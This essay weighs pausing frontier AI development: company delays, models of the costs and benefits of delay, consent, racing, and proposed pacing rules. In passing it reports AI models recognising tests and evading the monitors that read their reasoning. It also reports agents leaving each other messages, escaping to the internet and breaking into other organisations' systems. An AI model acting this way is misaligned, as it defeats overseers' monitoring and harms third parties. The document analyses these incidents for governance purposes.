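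GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz argues that a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. His point about the tests is persuasive, given the signs that Astra recognises them.

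Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, even after the company has paid for the training and set a date.

### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei denied any link to a security incident or a credible fear of one. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

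Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to safeguards that were too weak to prevent misuse.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The latest came out on 9 November, 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5. At the same interval, the next release would have been due in late December, so a hold announced on 30 November might have little effect at first. But Amodei says that some delays have already been costly.

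Anthropic used the time for work that would be hard to fit into an 11-day pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. It is also improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Before it adds a major new algorithm to training, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether staff could still monitor the resulting model.

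Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building and running models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the first group moved indefinitely. If the staff stay in their new roles, the transfers could matter more than the six-week pause, because they would speed up fixes and slow capability research long after pretraining starts.

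Anthropic fixed 18,000 security issues. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI searches were finding across the industry, but it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Comparing these issues with the results of a second, independent search would give a rough estimate of how many remain.

The delay was also not purely a precaution. It followed the break-ins that Anthropic discovered in the summer, and came 20 days after the company told investors that its progress had passed its own acceleration threshold. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins two major standards meant to resist future quantum computers. Business Standard reports that the method poses no practical threat to current systems, though it lowered Anthropic's long-term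 confidence in aspects of those standards.

### Companies that kept releasing

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, but Mowshowitz independently describes a very positive reception for the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon. One user told him Neon solved problems no other model could, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Freedom Bunker also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

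ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Chinese developers affect decisions about whether to delay a release even when they are behind. Amodei estimates that their models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies kept developing at the same speed.

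In Gan's model, the other companies slow down somewhat when one holds back. Google's autumn releases show no sign of this, but they are a poor test because they reflect training decisions made months earlier. A better test would be whether Google or OpenAI changes its plans for early 2027 in response to Anthropic's delay.

### What waiting cost

The companies say that waiting sets them back, but they don't put a figure on the loss. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei, who thinks Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by holding Mythos back, called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use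 up about half the lead.

Some safety measures continue to slow work after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed supply of computers, those models would do 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work as before. Over a year, the lost output would equal almost nine weeks of work, far more than the two-week RL pause. The effect on the company's overall pace should be smaller, because not all research involves running models.

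Stricter safeguards can also reduce sales for as long as they remain in place. Amodei said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the pretraining delay. On a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, that is roughly $90 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and The Straits Times reports that they had wavered since the company went public. Investors might have welcomed the extra safety work or expected the next model to be very strong. But the rise suggests that a public company can announce a delay of this length without an immediate fall in its share price.

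Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not leave OpenAI with an uncompetitive product for long. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%. The company lost several weeks of sales of a better model, and perhaps some customers, but it could apply what it had learned to the next version.

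Protesters and safety researchers judged the companies differently from investors. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay might offset some of its cost by helping Anthropic recruit and keep people who share these worries.

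### Whether the reason for a pause matters

OpenAI's pauses after incidents were broad but short. The company stopped reinforcement learning on some of its best models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, and still released GPT-6 Astra during that period. The measures Anthropic took without an incident were narrower but lasted longer, at four months for Mythos and at least six weeks for pretraining.

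When an incident prompts a pause, staff can resume work once they think they have fixed the flaw it exposed. This condition is fairly concrete, but it encourages a company to look mainly for similar flaws. OpenAI spent the summer isolating its research systems but still missed a configuration error that let a model reach the internet in September. When the company then had agents attack its defences without following a known route, they found several more ways out.

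Companies also have good reason to end an unplanned pause quickly, because they have already committed computers and staff to the interrupted work. When a company plans a delay, it can move the computers to another project and assign people to jobs that take months, such as Anthropic's work on new clusters and software.

The weakness of a planned delay is that it has no clear condition for ending. Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied, but it has not named a test that would keep it from starting. Its hold on Mythos had a clearer condition, because it was waiting for particular safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's rule for Astra was clearer still, because each internal project had to meet the new security requirements before it could resume.

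None of this shows that planned delays produce safer models. The results of the pretraining delay are not yet known, and the two companies differ in many other ways. OpenAI's September pause may also have worked better than its August pause because the company had learned from the first.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Outside evaluators have tested some of the models and systems involved, but they have not publicly confirmed that any of these pauses achieved its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Astra before its release, but they examined how the model behaved, not whether OpenAI's research systems could contain it.

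METR and Redwood Research examined those systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities on 22 October, according to The Straits Times. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

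METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast the company's models were improving. Its published findings include little about whether Anthropic's security has improved. The figures on staff transfers and security fixes come from Anthropic.

A company could have outside evaluators attack its repaired systems during a pause. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, so a visit of that length would fit within even an 11-day pause. The company would have to invite the evaluators early and wait for their findings before resuming training.

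## Who bears the risk and the cost of delay

Even if a pause makes AI safer, some people will die of diseases that a more capable model might have helped to cure. Going faster puts everyone at risk, including people who will never use the technology. Better measurements could narrow the estimates of both harms, but they can't settle how much one person's risk should count against another's.

### What a year is worth in lives

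About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths once its medical benefits arrive, and a year's delay in developing it postpones those benefits by a year. The delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. A 0.075% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people also amounts to 6 million deaths on average. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300.

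How easy that is to achieve depends on how large the risk is and what fraction of it a year of safety research removes. The last two columns of the table show how high the initial risk must be for a year's delay to save lives.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Fall in risk needed (points) | Starting risk needed if research removes 10% of it | Starting risk needed if research removes 1% of it |
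|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.075% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 3.75% | 37.5% |

In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. At a 5% risk, when AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay saves lives if safety research during that year removes at least 1.5% of the risk. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the research has to remove at least 7.5%. Nobody has measured how much it would remove. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive, which Gan considers a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on. A delay could even increase the risk, since existing models remain dangerous in the meantime.

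When both numbers are this uncertain, their averages matter more than their most likely values. Suppose a year's research has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of cutting the risk by a full point. The average cut is 0.1 points, or 8 million lives, which is more than the 6 million lost to the delay. The delay is worthwhile on average, even though it will probably lead to more deaths. Likewise, if AI is equally likely to prevent 1% or 50% of deaths, the average is about 25%, and the delay must cut the risk by 0.19 points to break even.

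The calculation counts all deaths equally, though most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, the required fall would be only 0.019 points. But if a catastrophe killed half of humanity instead of everyone, the required fall would double. The calculation also excludes a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody, though many people would consider that terrible.

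### Bostrom's case for moving soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, is surprisingly permissive about building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. Bostrom rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die every day.

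Bostrom considers only people alive today and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be about 33%.

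The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show what risk to accept when waiting is possible. Bostrom's next model allows waiting. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two points. But 2.5% of people die each year in his model, and they would have lived in the 80% of cases where a launch today went well, so waiting also loses two points (80% × 2.5%). The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months.

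The best length of delay changes a lot with the other assumptions. Each row below keeps the same 20% risk and the same research, and adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years |

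The model also overstates the loss from a short wait. About 0.75% of people die each year, not the 2.5% the model assumes, because much of the world's population is young and deaths mostly occur late in life. At the actual rate, a year's wait loses about 0.6 points in the example while still lowering the risk by two points. The best wait would then be several years, even allowing for the rise in deaths as today's population ages.

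In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once a finished system exists, because researchers can test it and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for between four months and a little over a year. This conflicts with Gan's finding that a pause does most good at the start. Bostrom assumes that AI causes no catastrophe until somebody launches it, so it is safe to hold a finished system, whereas Gan assumes that a model is dangerous as soon as it exists. The incidents of 2026 fit Gan's assumption better, because OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them unreleased, broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

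Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful developers or into the military, or computers could keep improving so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent if people kept finding reasons to wait. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an example. He says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

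### Jones's trade between growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. He supposes that an AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending human life. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be equivalent to 12%, and they should stop immediately.

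At a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should still stop eventually, because as they get richer they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. The stopping point depends heavily on how quickly those gains shrink. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (log utility), they should continue for 40 years, by which point they would be 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, then under one standard formula they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

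Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks, so the model can't show whether to build AI. It does show that the acceptable risk can be one in three or one in 25, depending on which of two assumptions economists regularly make is used.

However, Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also extends life, because the benefits then don't shrink as people get richer. This explains much of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's, in which a life expectancy of 1,400 years makes the benefit very large.

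Jones's simplest model treats all the growth and all the risk as happening at once, so it cannot show whether a pause would help. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model to allow pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the results and, after correcting it, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### How much future people count

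Both Bostrom's 97% and the 0.075-point figure leave out people who have not been born. Suppose a catastrophe also prevents ten future lives for each person it kills, and those lives count equally. The total loss is then 88 billion lives, and a year's delay that loses 6 million lives is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.007 points. If trillions of people could live in the future, almost any real reduction in risk would justify a delay.

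Bostrom once argued for this view. In 2013 he claimed that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, as the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom's new conclusions come from different moral assumptions, not from new evidence that AI is safer.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The objection is strong because few people would be glad if their ancestors had taken that gamble. Bostrom replied that he does not think counting only existing people is correct overall, but that it may be part of a better view. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone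 who might ever live.

His reply is fair as a description of politics, but governments plan for people not yet born, for example when they store nuclear waste. Most people probably give future generations some weight, but not enough to make the deaths of living people negligible. Even a modest weight changes the calculation. If the loss of all future people counted as much as the death of everyone alive, the required fall in risk would halve.

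Economists often give later benefits less weight, a practice called discounting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that discounting can make fast growth worth having even when eventual extinction is certain, because people enjoy the growth first. A planner could reach that conclusion by choosing a high enough discount rate, without learning anything about AI.

### Risk without consent

The comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody can refuse to live in a world with superintelligence. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. He gives no survey evidence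 for this, and a survey would be worthwhile.

Patients who die during a delay have not consented to it either. Whether their lack of consent matters as much as that of people put at risk by faster development depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people think it is, and on that view a company that waits does not wrong patients in the way that a company wrongs the victims of a catastrophe it causes. The distinction does less to justify a government that stops a willing company from offering a cure to a willing patient.

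Societies let people impose risks on each other without everyone's agreement. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but the law limits how dangerously they may drive, courts can make them compensate the people they injure, and voters can change the rules after seeing the results. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone or ended human control would leave nobody able to enforce limits, compensate victims or change the rules. The case for seeking agreement beforehand is therefore much stronger for AI than for driving.

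Another reason to wait is that a catastrophe can't be undone, while a society that delays AI by a year can still develop it afterwards. But keeping that choice open doesn't help a person who dies during the year. The reason is also weaker if the pause is likely to become permanent.

### Who gains from speed

According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, because they have less time to wait and less to lose if it goes badly. If superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of a fatal outcome below 80% (20/25), while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25% (20/80). If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many moral views do, the best launch date moves earlier.

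However, this argument assumes that the worst off receive the benefits. In Bostrom's main model, everyone gets the same medicine on launch day, but new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Bostrom himself cites these delays to explain why AI short of AGI is unlikely to cut death rates quickly. If trials determine when cures arrive, delaying an AI model by a month may delay cures by less than a month. If poor countries get the cures last, their people share the risk from the first day but wait longest for the benefit.

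Investors and employees of AI companies profit from speed immediately, while everyone in the world shares the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that it can be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and for selfish actors to accept even more. Better safety methods might therefore not reduce the total risk, because such actors could use them to go faster. Because of this incentive, a company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable should carry less weight than the same judgement from someone with nothing to gain.

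### When others will build it anyway

AI developers often argue that a careful company must keep up because less careful ones will go ahead regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the same argument applied to countries, which holds that the United States must reach AGI before China. The paper models this as a game in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

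They dispute these rankings because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and being first may not bring the power to dominate others. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5. A country then does better by holding back if it is at least 80% sure its rival will too. If racing alone is worth only 1, it needs to be 50% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why the danger of racing and confidence in the rival both matter.

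Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that a race could start a war, that the United States could lose the race to China, or that both countries could lose control of AI.

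A country can reach AGI without racing by following a few months behind the leader. Chinese companies seem to be doing this. That is a good reason to limit how long American companies slow down, but not to reject a shorter delay.

#### Amodei's defence

Amodei argues that Anthropic improves the whole industry by example, and that the overall risk is lower than if it did not exist. He doesn't claim that it has to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He rejects a complete stop to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers could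 build AI safely.

The recruitment story is plausible, though it comes from the company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. He also says Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks of AI very small.

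Whether a careful company reduces the danger also depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless developer reaches a dangerous capability first, and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of getting there first, the average risk is 15%. But joining doesn't reduce the risk if it brings the date forward by a year and a year of safety research would have cut the 20% risk by a quarter, because the risk without the company would also have been 15%.

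Anthropic's record casts some doubt on the assumption that it is more careful. It took longer than OpenAI to discover break-ins by its own models, though it also chose to hold back Mythos and delay pretraining. In Gan's model, one company's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points even though its two rivals keep racing. That estimate depends on Gan's assumptions, but it is 240 times the 0.075-point cut needed to justify a year's delay in the earlier calculation. "Others will do it anyway" can be a good reason to expect less from acting alone, but it doesn't show that acting alone is pointless.

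### What individual employees owe

An employee can make the same argument, since the company could hire somebody else. It has some force for ordinary coding, because a replacement might do the job almost as well. It has much less force when the employee has seen a fault, because a replacement who hasn't seen it can't report it.

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue, although responders had found agents leaving each other messages. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff's advice may have been reasonable given what they knew, but the case shows how much can depend on a few people. At a minimum, employees who see such a problem should report it, say how uncertain they are, and refuse to describe a system as safer than they believe it to be. The company also has to give them the authority to stop work and protect them if they raise a false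 alarm.

Whether someone should leave is harder to decide. Staff who stay can find faults and influence decisions, but they may also help the company go faster. Moving from capability research to safety research can achieve more than leaving, because it slows one and speeds up the other. Staff who own shares have a financial interest in the company, so they should be wary of their own reasons for staying, just as outsiders should be wary of the company's reasons. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that applicants have some power too, since companies learn why people turn them down.

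### What people say they want

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employee statement published in July, had 1,386 signatures. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

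Many people who work for competing developers want the option to slow down together, which weakens the claim that those developers will certainly go ahead. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Another signatory warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

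The statement doesn't show what most employees think, because signing was voluntary and the statement doesn't report how many declined. The signatories know more about the technology than almost anyone, but they can't consent to its risks on behalf of the public.

Researchers outside the companies have been less united. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinions may have changed since then, because agents can now work alone for hours and break into other companies' systems.

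People's answers about these tradeoffs depend on how the question is asked. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Asking them to think about the long-term consequences could well change their answers. Asking whether people want AI to be "slower and safer" presupposes that slower is safer and leaves out the patients who would wait longer for a cure. A fairer poll would state both the risks of moving fast and the harms of delay, and vary the numbers to find out how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

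Governments can't safely guess people's preferences. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for these patients systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Leaders who speak for the old and sick in the debate about AI could also misjudge their preferences, in either direction.

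A careful poll is evidence of what people would accept, but consent also requires that they understand the risk and can refuse it. Experts can't yet tell them how large the risk is. A large majority against going faster would be a strong reason to stop and ask why. A majority in favour could give a government some authority to proceed, but a poll of Americans would represent only about 4% of the people at risk. Even a worldwide majority could not consent for those who said no, or for children too young to be asked.

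## Rules proposed for setting the pace

A company or government needs a rule for when to slow AI development and by how much, because even a large majority in favour of slowing down would not settle either question. The rule needs a trigger, so that staff know when it applies, and a measurement that shows whether they have followed it. The table lists the main proposals.

| Rule | What triggers it | What somebody must measure | Who has adopted it |
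|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds tied to safeguards | A model gains a dangerous ability | The ability and the strength of the safeguards | Anthropic, OpenAI and others, voluntarily |
| Safety case before training | A company plans a large training run | Whether the evidence shows that the run is safe enough | OpenAI backed the idea in September 2026 |
| Legal checkpoints | A model reaches a set level of capability | Whether it has specific safety properties | Nobody |
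| Waiting period | A company finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Which model each research project uses | Anthropic, for 14 days |
| Compute shares | Always applies | What the company's computers are doing | Nobody |
| Lag on research models | Always applies | The age of the models used for research | Nobody |
| Monthly risk cap | The estimated risk reaches the cap | The chance of a catastrophe | Nobody |
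| Perplexity limit | A model would predict text better than a set level | Perplexity on a shared set of text | Nobody, though three companies have published scores |

### Thresholds tied to safeguards

A company can promise what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company won't release the model without filters against such requests. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these promises if-then commitments. They don't slow down a company whose models are harmless, and nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive.

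Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind and that other leading companies followed with similar policies. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3 protections, after testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

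The rule fails if the tests underestimate a model, or if the company rewrites the rule before having to follow it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had set broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

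Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little while its rivals keep going. But Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to pause. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether it did, because they can't see how good rivals' unreleased models are.

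Karnofsky expected companies to revise their commitments. He compares early ones to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds problems. He favours this approach because thorough research on AI risk could easily take decades. He suggests judging companies on how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This is a reasonable defence of moving a threshold after tests show that it was in the wrong place, but a weaker defence of the February change, because a competitor's progress is not evidence that Anthropic's models are safer.

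### Safety cases and checkpoints

A safety case requires a company to argue that its system is safe enough, rather than wait for a test to show that it is dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI backed the use of safety cases before training runs. Stopping is easiest at that point, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't break into computer systems.

Before training a model, a company can show that the training computers have no route to the internet and that monitors cover every run, but it can't test the model itself. It can only predict how the model will behave, based on earlier models. The safety case also depends on every part of its argument being true. If it rests on five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, it has only a 77% chance of being sound (0.95^5).

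Amodei's checkpoints apply to models that already exist. NDTV Profit describes a possible system in which a company would need evidence of specific safety properties before further developing or deploying a model that reaches a defined capability threshold. This resembles Anthropic's own policy, but under the law Amodei now proposes, the company would not have the final say. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't match its capability, according to the principles listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before release.

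The AI Futures Project supports giving governments this power but doesn't think it is the best way to set the pace. Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that disputes over which models to block seem unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have governments decide than rely on companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. His doubt about the evidence is well founded, since tests become less reliable when models recognise them.

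A regulator can also make mistakes or abuse its power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Published reasons and a right of appeal would also help. But an appeal takes time, and somebody has to decide whether the company can use the model in the meantime.

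The wording of a law could weaken it considerably. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress before Amodei's essay. Only the Commerce Department could have sought a court order against a model, and it would have had to show an immediate danger that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so the government might not have been able to act on that warning. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should now be mainly a floor, with states able to set stricter rules in most areas.

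### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It can still use the new model for safety and security research during that time. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

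A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with its older model. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days. If *r* is 1.5, the delay is 20 days for a 60-day wait, 30 days for a 90-day wait, and less than five days for a 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, assuming that six more generations of Claude pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI and that no progress happens during the waits. He considers that total hopelessly inadequate. He also calls the assumptions optimistic, which is consistent with the formula, since the total falls to 28 days when *r* is 1.5.

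Lifland reports very uncertain forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model. If the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile, partly because it gives the company practice at waiting. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

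The wait also has to be long enough for people to notice a fault. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days, but Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest April break-in. A 90-day wait might just have covered that delay, but a 14-day wait would have ended long before the discovery.

A company could also get around the rule without openly breaking it. Several small improvements might each fall short of "significantly greater" capabilities but add up to a large one. A company could also call a project safety research even though it makes the next model more capable. For example, training a model to remember instructions during long tasks makes it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety research, and that nobody has committed to checking which projects use the new model. Amodei concedes in the same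 essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Limits on computing power, old models and monthly risk

Gan describes stronger limits that the AI Futures Project has suggested. One would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, compared with half for a company racing at full speed in Gan's scenario.

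Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so with a tenth of the computing power the company would work at about 32% of its former speed (√0.1). The limit weakens over time. If total computing power doubles every six months, 5% of it will equal the original half after about 20 months. A regulator that wanted to keep the same speed would have to keep lowering the share.

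Chips and data centres are easier to count than dangerous abilities, but the regulator also has to know what the computers are used for. A company could label other experiments as safety research, or sell computing power to a customer that builds AI models. The requirement to publish safety research makes mislabelling easier to spot, because outsiders can judge whether the results are useful.

Amodei thinks companies could get around compute limits more easily than assessments of how models behave, while Lifland considers limits on research compute more promising than blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Their disagreement depends largely on which measurement is easier to fake. At present compute use is probably harder to fake, since an inspector can check records of it without relying on a model to behave naturally during a test. But a compute limit applies equally to dangerous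 and harmless research.

Another of the project's example rules would require companies to use models at least nine months old for capability research, which would work like a very long waiting period. The table shows how much weaker the research model would be if the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates.

| Length of wait | Task length, as a share of the newest model's |
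|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| Nine months | 21% |

These figures assume steady progress, and task length is only a rough guide to how much a model helps with research. The company would also still have its newest models, so the danger from them would last longer, as Gan's work on delay shows.

The project's example of a risk cap allows each company at most a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. A company could move as fast as it liked if it kept its risk below that level. But if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30% (1 − 0.99^36).

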